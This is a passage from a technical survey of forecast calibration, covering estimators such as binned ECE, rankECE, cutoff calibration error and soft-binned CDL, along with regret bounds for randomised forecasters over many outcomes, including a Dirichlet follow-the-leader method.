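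Population A is calibrated except for the tiny differences between its forecasts and 0.5. In population B the true frequency for every forecast is 0 or 1, so the ECE is about 0.5 and the average squared gap is about 0.25. If no forecast repeats, the evaluator sees independent fair coin flips in both populations. Averaged over the advance flips, any estimate of the squared gap therefore has the same expected value in both, and that value is off by at least 0.125 for at least one of them. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state a matching bound in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. If the model's possible forecasts include an interval around c, the expected value of any estimator is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 for some population, whatever the sample size.

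The sample starts to distinguish the two populations when forecasts repeat, which takes roughly √N cases. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem with the same quadratic scaling in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* If a procedure fits a model to n cases and guarantees a low ECE on every population, most of the model's forecasts must come from a set of at most n² values, unless outcomes are nearly certain. Chirag Gupta and colleagues proved an asymptotic version in 2020, in which no recalibration method with such a guarantee can give a different forecast to every case.

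A model that writes whole percentages has at most 101 possible forecasts, so this obstacle doesn't apply to it. Token-level probabilities rarely repeat, so an evaluator needs a way to pool nearby forecasts. Pooling relies on the assumption that population B is unrealistic. Few people would expect an event to be certain when the forecast is 50.01% and impossible when it is 50.02%.

### Rounding forecasts into bins

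Binned ECE rounds each forecast down to a multiple of 1/m before computing the ECE. Bairaktari and colleagues double the result. Because CDL ≤ 2 × ECE, the doubled value is a guarantee for every user who rounds forecasts the same way before choosing an action, but not for users who act on the unrounded forecasts.

Choosing the number of bins involves the same tradeoff as in Foster's procedure. With m bins and T forecasts, rounding moves a forecast by up to 1/m, and chance shifts the observed frequencies by about √(m/T). Both errors are of order T^(−1/3) when m is close to T^(1/3). With 1,000 forecasts and ten bins, each is about 0.1. A variant called smooth ECE adds random noise to the forecasts instead of rounding them, and its error shrinks at the same rate.

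Using too many bins makes calibrated models look worse than they are. Chatterjee and Barber calculate this bias for a calibrated model with forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 1,000 forecasts in 50 equal bins, the estimated mean squared gap averages about 0.008, which corresponds to a typical gap of nine percentage points, although the true value is zero. Using too few bins can hide errors, because forecasts that are too high cancel out those that are too low in the same bin.

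### Comparing neighbours in a sorted list

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, doesn't require choosing bins. The evaluator sorts the cases by forecast, computes each error (outcome minus forecast), multiplies each error by the next one in the list, and divides the sum of these products by the number of cases.

Suppose two neighbouring cases have nearly the same forecast p, and the true frequency there is q. Each error averages q − p, and the chance variation around that average is independent between the two cases. The product of the two errors therefore averages close to (q − p)². Squaring a single error would also add the outcome's full variance, which is why the plug-in estimate fails.

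The expected value of rankECE lies between zero and the true average squared gap. It falls short of the true value by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap q − p as the forecast goes from 0 to 1. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, the gap is always 0.2 in size but switches sign, completing 25 cycles over the range of forecasts, so the average squared gap is 0.04. With 10,000 cases, the expected rankECE is at least 0.038, whereas a binned measure with ten bins can't exceed 0.016.

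A high rankECE is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a low one shows calibration only if the gap doesn't vary too wildly. In population B, where neighbouring forecasts have unrelated outcomes, the expected rankECE is close to zero. The impossibility result still applies to rankECE, but the measure errs only by understating miscalibration.

The estimate can also be used to test for perfect calibration. With n forecasts from a calibrated model, it is approximately normal around zero, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25/√n. With 10,000 forecasts near 50%, an estimate above about 0.004 would be significant at the 5% level.

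In simulations with known frequencies, rankECE came closer to the true squared gap than binned estimates did. Chatterjee and Barber found the same for four pretrained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, though the "true" value in that test was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

### Distance to calibration and smooth calibration error

The distance to calibration is the smallest average change in the forecasts that would make them calibrated. Unlike the ECE, it barely changes when the forecasts barely change. This stability makes it unsuitable for protecting users with sharp thresholds.

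Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which an event happens in 75% of cases. The model's forecast is slightly below 75% whenever the event is going to happen and slightly above 75% whenever it isn't. Moving every forecast to exactly 75% would make the model calibrated, so its distance from calibration is tiny. But someone who acts only on forecasts of at least 75% acts exactly when the event won't happen. If each false alarm carries a loss of 0.75 and each miss a loss of 0.25, the average loss is 0.375. Acting only on forecasts below 75% would reduce it to zero.

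The distance is also hard to work with. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, reports two results that Qiao proved in 2026. Computing the distance can be NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases, and the plug-in estimate needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples to come within ε of the true value. Rossellini and colleagues cite a faster rate of T^(−1/2) for T samples. The two claims are compatible only if they concern different estimates or definitions. One easier definition, the lower distance to calibration, allows the replacement forecasts to be random.

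Smooth calibration error, which weights errors by a function that changes gradually with the forecast, is always between half and twice the lower distance. An evaluator can estimate it from a sample with an error of order T^(−1/2). But to give users a guarantee, the evaluator has to take its square root, which increases the estimation error to order T^(−1/4).

An example adapted from Bairaktari and colleagues' proof shows why the square root is necessary. A model states a 49% chance of heads for half of a series of fair coin flips and 51% for the other half, so its smooth calibration error is 0.0001. A user gets 1 for correctly predicting heads and 0.99 for correctly predicting tails, and so should predict heads when its probability is above about 49.7%. After each forecast of 49%, the user predicts tails and earns 0.005 less on average than predicting heads would. Over all flips the average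 loss is 0.0025, which is 25 times the smooth error. Always predicting heads after "49%" wouldn't solve the problem, because another model with the same smooth error might state 49% when that is almost exactly right.

### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure between the distance and the ECE. The cutoff calibration error is the largest value, over all intervals I of stated probabilities, of

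| average of (y − p) over all cases, counting only those with p in I |.

It is essentially the same as the step calibration error of Qiao and Zhao, and is likewise 0.05 for the 0.7 and 0.3 forecasts.

The guarantee limits how much a user with one threshold could gain by remapping the forecasts monotonically, for instance by reading every "0.3" as 0.2 and every "0.7" as 0.8. An increasing remapping has the same effect as moving the user's threshold, so it changes the user's action only on one interval. Suppose the threshold rises from v to w. The user no longer acts on forecasts between v and w, which lowers Rossellini and colleagues' loss by v − y per case. Every forecast p in the interval is at least v, so the total gain is at most the total of p − y over those cases, which is at most the cutoff error. Decreasing remappings can change the action on two intervals, so the general bound is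 twice the cutoff error.

The plug-in estimate works here because intervals are a simple family. For any model and population, the estimate from T questions is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√T of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence this is about 22.4/√T, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 50,000 questions. The constant appears to be much larger than necessary. In Bairaktari and colleagues' experiments, the estimate from 1,000 cases had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016.

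Rossellini and colleagues tested the guarantees in 100 simulation runs. In each, they fitted a logistic regression to 500 points from a population whose true probabilities mixed a straight line with a parabola, so the model was badly misspecified in some runs and nearly correct in others. They measured how much a user with a threshold of 0.35 could gain from remapping the forecasts. Runs with a small ECE or cutoff error had small potential gains. The distance to calibration was only noisily related to the gains, and sometimes barely related at all. Because the simulation used the true probabilities to compute all three measures, it shows which are useful for decisions but not how easily they can be estimated from a sample.

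Recalibrating forecasts with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing function from forecasts to outcomes, guarantees a bound of order 1/√T on the cutoff error. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, has no such guarantee. In one of Rossellini and colleagues' examples, it leaves the model miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) covers any family of replacement rules, not only monotone remappings. Bairaktari and colleagues report that the estimation error then depends on the family's VC dimension after thresholding, which is the largest number of forecasts that the family can divide between two sides of a threshold in every possible way. This dimension is small for monotone rules and k + 1 for rules that may cross a threshold up to k times, so richer families need larger samples. For the family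 of all possible rules, the dimension is infinite and the measure is no longer testable.

### Soft-binned CDL

Bairaktari and colleagues keep all replacement rules and change how the user responds to a forecast. Their soft-binned CDL (SCDL) takes four steps.

1. Choose a power of two, m, and round each forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with chances that leave its average unchanged. With m = 4, a forecast of 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 80% and 0.5 with probability 20%.
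2. For each multiple j/m, find πⱼ, the share of forecasts rounded to it, and qⱼ, the frequency of the event in those cases.
3. For each i, add up πⱼ(qⱼ − (i + 1)/m) over j ≤ i and πⱼ(i/m − qⱼ) over j > i, leaving out negative terms. The largest of these sums is SCDLₘ.
4. For each m, take the larger of SCDLₘ and 1/m. The SCDL is the smallest of these values.

Each i in step 3 stands for users with thresholds between i/m and (i + 1)/m. These users lose when a rounded forecast is on one side of their threshold and the true frequency is on the other. A term counts only if the frequency lies beyond the far edge of the interval, so that rounding alone can't make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Doubling m halves 1/m and never lowers SCDLₘ, so step 4 finds the grid on which the two balance.

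For the 0.7 and 0.3 forecasts, SCDLₘ is 0.01 at m = 8, 0.02 at m = 16, 0.025 at m = 32 and 0.041 at m = 64. The larger of SCDLₘ and 1/m is smallest at m = 32, so the SCDL is 1/32, or about 0.031.

The guarantee applies to a user who rounds the forecasts in the same random way and then takes the best action for the rounded value. For every decision problem with utilities between 0 and 1, this user's swap regret is at most

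2 × SCDL + 2/m ≤ 4 × SCDL.

In the example, the bound is 0.125. The SCDL is zero exactly when the forecasts are calibrated, and small changes to the forecasts change it only slightly. Ordinary rounding down would preserve the guarantee for users but not this continuity.

The improvement over binned ECE has the same source as Hu and Wu's faster rate on sequences. For a calibrated model, chance errors matter only in bins near the user's threshold. These errors contribute about m/T instead of √(m/T), which allows about √T bins and a total error of order T^(−1/2), up to logarithms. A badly miscalibrated model has larger chance errors, but step 4 then selects a coarser grid. For any population, the expected difference between the sample's SCDL and the true SCDL is of order T^(−1/2)(log T)^(3/2). No measure that protects all users can do much better, because fair coin flips again give a lower bound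 of order T^(−1/2). The theorem doesn't give explicit constants, so an evaluator can't yet use it to decide how many questions to collect.

| Measure | What a small value guarantees | Estimation error | Forecasts for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | Low swap regret at face value | Does not shrink | No number is enough |
| Binned ECE | Low swap regret after rounding | T^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
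| Smooth calibration error | No direct guarantee for users | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Its square root | Low swap regret under a suitable response rule | T^(−1/4) | 100,000,000 |
| Cutoff calibration error | Little to gain from monotone remapping | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Soft-binned CDL | Low swap regret after rounding | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

Bairaktari and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 cases in Rossellini and colleagues' simulated populations. When the true probabilities followed the straight line, the SCDL had a standard deviation of 0.003, against 0.011 to 0.014 for binned ECE, cutoff error and smooth calibration error. When they followed the parabola, its standard deviation was 0.034, about twice that of cutoff and smooth error but half that of binned ECE. The SCDL values were also often smaller than the others, so a smaller standard deviation did not always mean greater relative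 precision. With mostly parabolic probabilities, the SCDL was 0.080 ± 0.014 and the cutoff error 0.110 ± 0.016, which makes the cutoff estimate slightly more precise relative to its size.

### Are monotone remappings enough?

Rossellini and colleagues argue that full swap regret compares users with an unrealistic standard. Nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, even if past data favoured that rule. A pattern that favours such a rule may well be overfitting, and if it is real, they think whoever builds the forecaster should fix it. They add that doctors work with risk categories and seldom need to tell 73% from 74%.

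Bairaktari and colleagues object that restricting the replacement rules requires a hard-to-verify assumption about the forecaster's errors, whereas the user fully controls rounding. They also write that monotone rules miss systematic overconfidence and underconfidence. This second objection seems mistaken, because the 0.7 and 0.3 forecasts are underconfident, a monotone remapping corrects them, and their cutoff error is well above zero.

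The cutoff error misses errors that alternate between too high and too low. Suppose a model uses 100 closely spaced probabilities equally often, alternately ten percentage points too high and ten too low (ignoring the ends of the range). Neighbouring errors cancel, so the cutoff error is only 0.001. The ECE is 0.1, and the user who names a number has a swap regret of 0.01, ten times the cutoff error. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that changing how the user responds to forecasts can't avoid this problem. For any response rule, some forecasts have a cutoff error of ε but leave this user with swap regret of order ε^(2/3). They credit ChatGPT Pro with the proof.

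Users with few actions can lose much less. Someone who trusts the forecasts takes each action on one interval of stated probabilities, where its expected utility under the forecasts is at least as high as that of any other action. Switching to another action can therefore gain only from the difference between outcomes and forecasts on that interval. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, that gain is at most twice the cutoff error. Swap regret is then at most twice the number of actions times the cutoff error, and this holds for all rules, not only monotone ones. Roth and Shi proved a bound of this form. In the alternating example, a user with three actions loses at most 0.006.

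Bairaktari and colleagues' second experiment uses a forecaster that states 1 − f when the fitted model's probability is f. The experiment measures the swap regret of a user with a threshold of 0.35 who could replace the action separately for each forecast. Across 200 simulated populations, the cutoff error no longer tracked this swap regret, though it remained an upper bound. The SCDL correlated moderately with the swap regret, and binned ECE correlated strongly, even though the user did not round the forecasts. Such a forecaster is unusual, and a sensible user with a record of outcomes would soon notice and correct the reversal. The alternating errors are a better argument for the SCDL, but they matter mainly for software that responds to the exact probability. For a person choosing between relying on an answer, checking it and ignoring it, the cutoff error gives nearly the same protection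 and has explicit constants.

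## Regret bounds for more than two outcomes

The results on U-calibration so far concern yes/no events. Many forecasts cover more outcomes, such as the four options of a multiple-choice question or the thousands of tokens a language model could write next. With K outcomes, the definition of the error stays the same, and the constant forecast is the list of K base rates. Calibration still protects every user, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the U-calibration error is at most twice the total calibration error on every sequence. The calibration error here is the sum of the gaps for all K outcomes. With two outcomes, this sum counts the same gap twice, which explains the earlier factor of 4. However, the reduction to users with a single threshold no longer holds.

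### Checking one outcome at a time

One-vs-all tests split each forecast into K yes/no forecasts ("will it be A?", "will it be B?") and test each one separately. Kleinberg and colleagues note that these tests are common in practice and show that they can miss a large U-calibration error. Their example has three outcomes and nine epochs of T/9 rounds each, with the forecast and the outcome staying the same within each epoch.

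| Epochs | Forecast for outcomes 1, 2 and 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (2/3, 0, 1/3) | 1 |
| 3 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2 |
| 6 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 3 |
| 9 | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 3 |

The forecaster gives outcome 1 a probability of 2/3 in epochs 1, 2 and 6, and it happens in two of those three. The probability is 1/3 in epochs 3, 4 and 5, and the outcome happens in one of them. The probability is 0 in the last three epochs, and the outcome never happens in them. The same pattern holds for outcomes 2 and 3, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on all three yes/no tests.

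A user with two actions, H and L, gains 3, 6 or 5 from H when the outcome is 1, 2 or 3, and 5, 3 or 0 from L. At the base rate of one third each, H has the higher expected gain (14/3 against 8/3), so a user who ignores the forecasts always chooses H. Of the six different forecasts, only (2/3, 1/3, 0) gives L the higher expected gain (13/3 against 4). That forecast occurs only in epoch 6, when the outcome is always 2, so the user gains 3 from L instead of 6 from H. The regret is therefore 3 × T/9 = T/3, or T/9 after rescaling the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1.

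The yes/no tests miss this because they pool different forecasts. The test for outcome 1 groups epoch 6 with epochs 1 and 2, in which outcome 1 does happen, but the user responds to the whole forecast. Comparing whole forecasts with whole outcome distributions reveals the problem, because it gives a calibration error of 8/9 per forecast.

Some standard losses also fail to detect it. The Brier loss is a sum of K penalties, each of which depends on the probability of one outcome and whether that outcome happened. Forecasts that are calibrated on each outcome separately never have positive regret under a bounded proper loss of this kind. In the example, the forecasts' average Brier loss is 2/9, lower than the base rate's 1/3.

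### No small family of losses generates the rest

With two outcomes, every bounded proper loss is a mixture of V-shaped losses, which have a single parameter, the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more outcomes, no family of bounded proper losses with a fixed number of parameters is enough to produce every bounded proper loss as a mixture. The result assumes that the losses vary smoothly enough with the parameters (piecewise locally Lipschitz, in technical terms).

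The proof works by finding unsplittable losses. A loss is unsplittable if every mixture that produces it contains only rescaled copies of it, apart from linear terms, which don't affect regret. With two outcomes, these are the V-shaped losses. With four outcomes, the forecasts fill a three-dimensional region, and the concave function f of a user with N actions consists of N flat pieces. The slope of each piece is a point in three-dimensional space. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss is unsplittable if these N points are the corners of a bipyramid, a solid with two apexes that are each joined by an edge to every non-apex corner.

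To see why, suppose f is a mixture of several concave functions. Where f is linear, each component must be linear too, because concave functions can't cancel each other's curvature. At a crease between two pieces of f, the slope of each component must change in the same direction as the slope of f. The edges of a bipyramid are rigid enough to force these changes into the same proportions, so each component is a rescaled copy of f plus a linear term.

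A bipyramid is still a bipyramid after its corners move slightly, so the unsplittable losses with N actions have 3N free parameters. N has no upper limit, so no family with a fixed number of parameters can contain them all. Some users with many actions therefore have regrets that an evaluator can't calculate by adding up the regrets of simpler users.

The theorem does not rule out every shortcut, because it does not cover three outcomes and concerns only exact mixtures. A small family of scoring rules would be enough for an evaluator if its worst regret were always within a constant factor of the U-calibration error. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open whether such a family exists.

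### Searching for the worst loss directly

An evaluator can still compute the error for a given list of forecasts and outcomes. A loss affects the regret only through its values at the T stated forecasts and at the base rate, under each of the K outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues treat these K(T + 1) values as unknowns and maximise the regret subject to two kinds of constraint:

- Every value lies between −1 and 1.
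- For any two forecasts p and p′ in the list (including the base rate), someone who believes p expects a loss from stating p that is no higher than the loss from stating p′.

This is a convex program, and an algorithm can find the maximum to within any ε in time polynomial in T, K and log(1/ε). Every solution extends to a complete proper loss if each forecast p outside the list is given the loss values of whichever listed forecast has the lowest expected loss when p is true. A test with 1,000 different forecasts over four options has 4,004 unknowns and about a million constraints of the second kind.

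For the nine epochs, the maximum is 4/9 per forecast, four times the rescaled regret of the user with actions H and L. The worst-off user can abstain for a guaranteed gain of 1/3, or bet on any one outcome, gaining 1 if it happens and losing 1 otherwise. Betting is better than abstaining if the outcome's probability is above 2/3, and equally good at 2/3, which is the probability every forecast in the table gives its favourite. If the user settles these ties by betting in epochs 3, 6 and 9 and abstaining in the others, every bet loses and the regret is ⅓ × (⅓ + 1) = 4/9. (These choices become strict preferences if the loss from a wrong bet varies slightly with the outcome that happens.) If the user bet on the favourite in every epoch, two thirds of the bets would win and the regret would be zero.

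### Adding invented outcomes to the record

On a sequence, the forecaster has to randomise, as with two outcomes. Luo and colleagues add random noise to the record of past outcomes:

1. For each outcome, draw a random whole number from a geometric distribution with parameter √(K/T), and add it to the number of times the outcome has happened so far.
2. Divide each of the K totals by their sum, and state the resulting frequencies.

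Suppose T = 10,000 and K = 4, so the parameter is 0.02 and the random numbers average about 50. After 1,000 rounds, the four outcomes have happened 400, 300, 200 and 100 times, and the random numbers are 50, 20, 110 and 30. The totals are 450, 320, 310 and 130, so the forecast is about (0.37, 0.26, 0.26, 0.11).

The expected regret is at most 4√(KT) under every bounded proper loss, even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the earlier forecasts. The method is a version of Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds noise to the record of past outcomes and then takes the action that would have been best on the noisy record. Finding that action normally requires knowing the loss, but the frequencies in any record are the best constant forecast under every proper loss, so the method can give all users the same forecast.

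This depends on comparing the forecaster only with constant forecasts. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) compares a forecaster of yes/no events with the best predictor for each loss in a given class of predictors. It includes an impossibility result for the set of all bounded proper losses.

The bound of 4√(KT) has two equal parts. The first limits the regret of a hypothetical forecaster who can add the current outcome to the record before forecasting. This forecaster would have no regret if the invented outcomes were real. There are about √(T/K) invented outcomes for each of the K possible outcomes, or √(KT) in total, and each can add at most 2 to the regret. The second part limits the extra regret of the real forecaster, who doesn't know the current outcome. One extra real outcome is hard to distinguish from one extra invented outcome, so the two forecasters'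 forecasts can be matched to differ with a probability of only √(K/T) in each round. Over T rounds that makes about √(KT) differences, each adding at most 2 to the regret. More noise would shrink the second part and enlarge the first.

Kleinberg and colleagues used noise spread evenly between 0 and √T and proved a bound of 7K√T. For four outcomes and 10,000 rounds, their bound is 2,800 and the newer one is 800.

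### Why √(KT) is unavoidable

Luo and colleagues also prove that no forecaster can improve on √(KT) by more than a constant factor when T is at least 12K. They use the loss whose concave function is

f(p) = −½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|.

With K outcomes, this is the loss of a user who makes K half-sized bets, one for or against each outcome, with a threshold of 1/K. When K = 2, it is the V-shaped loss with threshold ½.

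Suppose the outcomes are independent and equally likely. Stating the true probability, 1/K for each outcome, gives an expected loss of f(1/K, …, 1/K) = 0. The loss is proper, so no other forecast has a lower expected loss, and no forecaster's expected total loss is below zero. The base rate is computed in hindsight, so it benefits when some outcomes happen more often than others by chance. If outcome i happens nᵢ times, the base rate's total loss is −½ Σ |nᵢ − T/K|. Each count typically differs from T/K by order √(T/K), so the K differences add up to order √(KT). The forecaster's expected regret is therefore at least of order √(KT). Since this is an average over random sequences, the regret must be at least as large on some fixed sequence.

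The constant in the proof is only about 3 × 10⁻¹², but a normal approximation to the counts gives a more useful figure. For four outcomes and 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is at least about 69, so the best possible guarantee is between about 69 and 800.

The loss in this proof adds up a separate penalty for each outcome, and losses of this kind can't detect the error in the nine epochs. They are enough to determine how fast worst-case regret must grow with K and T, but not to measure the error of a particular set of forecasts.

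### Slower growth for smooth losses

The loss in the lower bound jumps at its thresholds, and regret can grow much more slowly for losses without jumps. The bound of 2 + 2G ln T for forecasting the running average holds for any number of outcomes K, where G limits how fast the loss changes with the forecast. K affects the bound only through G, which is 2 for the Brier loss whatever K is, and √K for the spherical loss. Luo and colleagues prove that growth of order log T is unavoidable, even for the Brier loss with two outcomes. They extend the logarithmic rate to some losses that change arbitrarily fast near a probability of zero, provided that f is a sum of K functions, one for each probability, with continuous second derivatives between 0 and 1.

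Their randomised forecaster doesn't achieve this slower growth. Frongillo and colleagues point out that it has regret of order √T under the Brier loss, as ForecastHedge does, because the invented outcomes outnumber the real ones early on. In the example with T = 10,000 and K = 4, suppose the same outcome happens every time. After 50 rounds, the record contains about 50 real outcomes and 200 invented ones, so the forecaster still gives that outcome a probability of about 40%.

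The remedy that Frongillo and colleagues used for two outcomes doesn't carry over directly, because noise added separately to each probability can produce a list that doesn't sum to one, and it is unclear how to correct the list without making some users worse off. They therefore designed noise that never leaves the set of valid forecasts. If p is the running average, their forecaster states

pᵢ(1 + Sᵢ) for each outcome i,

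where S is a random vector of length at most σ, chosen so that Σ pᵢSᵢ = 0. This condition makes the probabilities sum to one, and none can be negative as long as σ is at most 1. They set σ = K^(3/4)/√T, which for four outcomes and 10,000 rounds moves each probability by at most 2.8% of its value.

The expected regret is then of order K^(5/4)√T under every bounded proper loss, up to logarithmic factors. A loss is β-smooth if moving the forecast by a distance d raises the loss by at most the slope in that direction times d, plus βd²/2. The Brier loss has β = 1. Because the noise averages to zero, the slope term disappears in expectation and only the squared-distance term remains, so the regret under a β-smooth loss is of order β log T + β√K log K.

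This forecaster was the first for more than two outcomes to combine near-√T regret in general with log T regret for smooth losses, but its guarantee is weaker for large K. With 100 outcomes, K^(5/4) is about 316, while √K is 10. To obtain √(KT) with Gaussian noise, Frongillo and colleagues had to allow forecasts that aren't valid probabilities.

### Drawing forecasts from a Dirichlet distribution

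Two months later, *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (Dewasurendra, 2026) removed the excess dependence on K with a simpler forecaster. Its first forecast is 1/K for every outcome. After that, it gives each past round an independent random weight from an exponential distribution and forecasts each outcome's share of the total weight. The shares follow a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the past outcome counts. Statisticians have used this reweighting method, called the Bayesian bootstrap, since 1981. The forecaster has no parameters to tune and doesn't need to know T in advance.

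With past counts of 400, 300, 200 and 100, the probability of the first outcome averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. If the event in a yes/no problem never happens, the forecaster states 50% once and 0 from then on. Its total Brier loss over a million rounds is then 0.25, while ForecastHedge's expected total is at least 119. The drawback is that the forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The first appearance of each outcome can add at most 2 to the regret under a bounded loss, but it would add an infinite amount under the logarithmic loss.

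Dewasurendra proves that the expected regret is at most 4√(ST) under every bounded proper loss, where S is the number of different outcomes that actually occur, and at most 2.5β(1 + ln T) under every β-smooth one. The proof rests on an identity about deleting one observation. Let c be the list of counts, n their total, and F(c) the average of f(P) when the forecast P comes from the Dirichlet distribution with counts c. If outcome j has happened at least once, then for every bounded proper loss

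E ℓ(P, j) = n F(c) − (n − 1) F(c with one j removed).

For example, suppose it has rained on three days out of four, and take the Brier loss for yes/no events, with f(q) = q(1 − q). F is 0.15 for the counts (3, 1) and 1/6 for (2, 1). The identity gives an average loss of 4 × 0.15 − 3 × 1/6 = 0.1 if it rains, which agrees with a direct calculation. For the exact frequencies without random weights, the loss can be smaller than the corresponding difference but never larger. The random weights turn this inequality into an equality, even for losses with jumps, because averaging over forecasts smooths the jumps out. (Dewasurendra used generative AI tools to help with the proofs, and also checked the identity numerically for several kinds of loss.)

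Now imagine a forecaster who draws each forecast after adding the current outcome to the counts. Write cₜ for the counts after round t. By the identity, the expected loss in round t is t F(cₜ) − (t − 1) F(cₜ₋₁). Over three rounds the total is

F(c₁) + [2F(c₂) − F(c₁)] + [3F(c₃) − 2F(c₂)] = 3F(c₃).

The sum over T rounds telescopes in the same way to T F(c_T). Forecasts drawn with the final counts average to the base rate β, and f is concave, so F(c_T) is at most f(β). Forecasting β in every round gives a total loss of T f(β), so the imaginary forecaster's regret is at most zero under any bounded proper loss.

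The real forecaster's counts do not include the current outcome. If that outcome has already happened m times, the missing count changes the distribution of forecasts by at most 1/(2√m) in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of forecasts). Losses differ by at most 2, so the expected loss in that round rises by at most 1/√m. For an outcome that happens N times, the sum 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … stays below 2√N, and summing over outcomes gives at most 2√(ST). The first appearances add at most 2S, which is no more than 2√(ST), so the total increase is at most 4√(ST).

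For β-smooth losses, the mean of each draw is the running average, and the draw's expected squared distance from that average is at most 1/t in round t. The noise therefore adds at most β/(2t) to the expected loss in round t, or at most about (β/2) ln T over all T rounds.

| Forecaster | Regret under any bounded proper loss | Regret under smooth losses | Needs T in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | Order T in the worst case | log T | No |
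| Kleinberg and colleagues | K√T | At least √T in the worst case | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | √(KT) | At least √T in the worst case | Yes |
| Frongillo and colleagues | K^(5/4)√T, up to logarithms | log T + √K log K | Yes |
| Dewasurendra | √(KT) | log T | No |

Both of Dewasurendra's rates are the best possible up to constants, but they cover only two classes of loss. *Calibeating for general proper losses* aims for the optimal regret under every proper loss that allows logarithmic regret. Frongillo and colleagues ask whether one forecaster could achieve each proper loss's own optimal rate. As far as they know, nobody has worked out which losses have which rates.

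### Choosing the loss before or after the draws

The bounds for the randomised forecasters in the table fix the loss before the forecaster makes any random draws. They limit the pseudo-U-calibration error,

max over ℓ of E[Reg(ℓ)],

where the average is over the draws. An evaluator who looks for the worst loss after seeing the forecasts measures something larger, whose expected value is

E[max over ℓ of Reg(ℓ)].

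The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster flips a fair coin. On heads, user A has a regret of 10 and user B has a regret of −10, and on tails these are swapped. Each user's expected regret is zero, so the pseudo-U-calibration error for these two users is zero. But after every flip one of the two has a regret of 10, and an evaluator who checks both users afterwards will always find it.

The weaker guarantee is enough for a user who already has a decision problem when the forecasts begin and cares only about the expected result, but not for an evaluator who runs the convex program on the finished record, because the program selects the loss based on all the draws. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that the two notions are interchangeable "for most practical purposes", but they prove a bound of order √T on the stronger one only for two outcomes.

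The distinction disappears for forecasters who don't randomise, so the running average's bound of 2 + 2G ln T holds even if the evaluator chooses afterwards among the losses with that limit G.

For their randomised forecaster, Luo and colleagues bound the stronger error over limited families of losses, assuming that the adversary fixes the outcomes in advance. The draws in different rounds are then independent, so the regret under any one loss exceeds 4√(KT) by more than √(2T ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. With M losses, the chance that any of them exceeds this limit is at most Mδ. Setting δ = 1/(TM) gives an expected worst regret of at most

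2 + 4√(KT) + √(2T ln(TM)).

For four outcomes and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,370 with a thousand losses and 1,481 with a million, so searching a long list of losses afterwards adds little to it.

The bound extends to an infinite family of losses if some finite list contains, for every loss in the family, one that is within ε of it at every forecast and outcome. The length of the shortest such list, called the covering number, replaces M in the bound, and the approximation adds 4εT. For the family of all mixtures of two given losses, a list of about 1/ε losses is enough, and setting ε = 1/T gives a bound of order √(KT) + √(T log T).

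This argument can't cover all bounded proper losses because it fails for V-shaped ones. A forecast between the thresholds of two V-shaped losses leads to opposite bets under the two losses, and their values differ by at least 1 for at least one outcome. This is true however close the thresholds are, so no single loss is closer than ½ to both, and no finite list of losses can approximate every V-shaped loss that closely. With two outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using the order of the thresholds, but nobody has found a substitute for that order with more outcomes.

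Luo and colleagues leave open the optimal rate for the stronger error, and Dewasurendra states that the Dirichlet result doesn't settle it. The lower bound of order √(KT) applies to the stronger error because that error is never smaller than the pseudo-U-calibration error. Calibrated forecasters give an upper bound, but with the classical grid method that bound grows as T^(K/(K+1)), or about T^0.91 for ten outcomes.

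## How many forecasts a certificate needs

The worst-case regret of order √(KT) describes the best online forecaster when outcomes arrive in the worst possible order. Its average regret is about √(K/T) per forecast, which falls to ε after roughly K/ε² rounds. This figure doesn't determine how long a test should be, because an evaluator uses a random sample of questions to estimate how much regret an existing model's forecasts would cause over the whole population of questions. If the true regret is 0.3 per forecast, asking more questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't lower the regret.

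A third number in the literature is how many past cases are needed to produce a calibrated forecaster. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that learning to be calibrated on each of many overlapping groups takes about 1/ε³ cases, or about 1/ε² if the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. Producing calibrated forecasts can be much easier than checking someone else's, because a learner can choose to state only a few different probabilities.

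A certificate gives the evaluator an upper limit on the true regret. This limit is the regret measured on the sample plus a tolerance ε, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

### One loss, a list of losses, every loss

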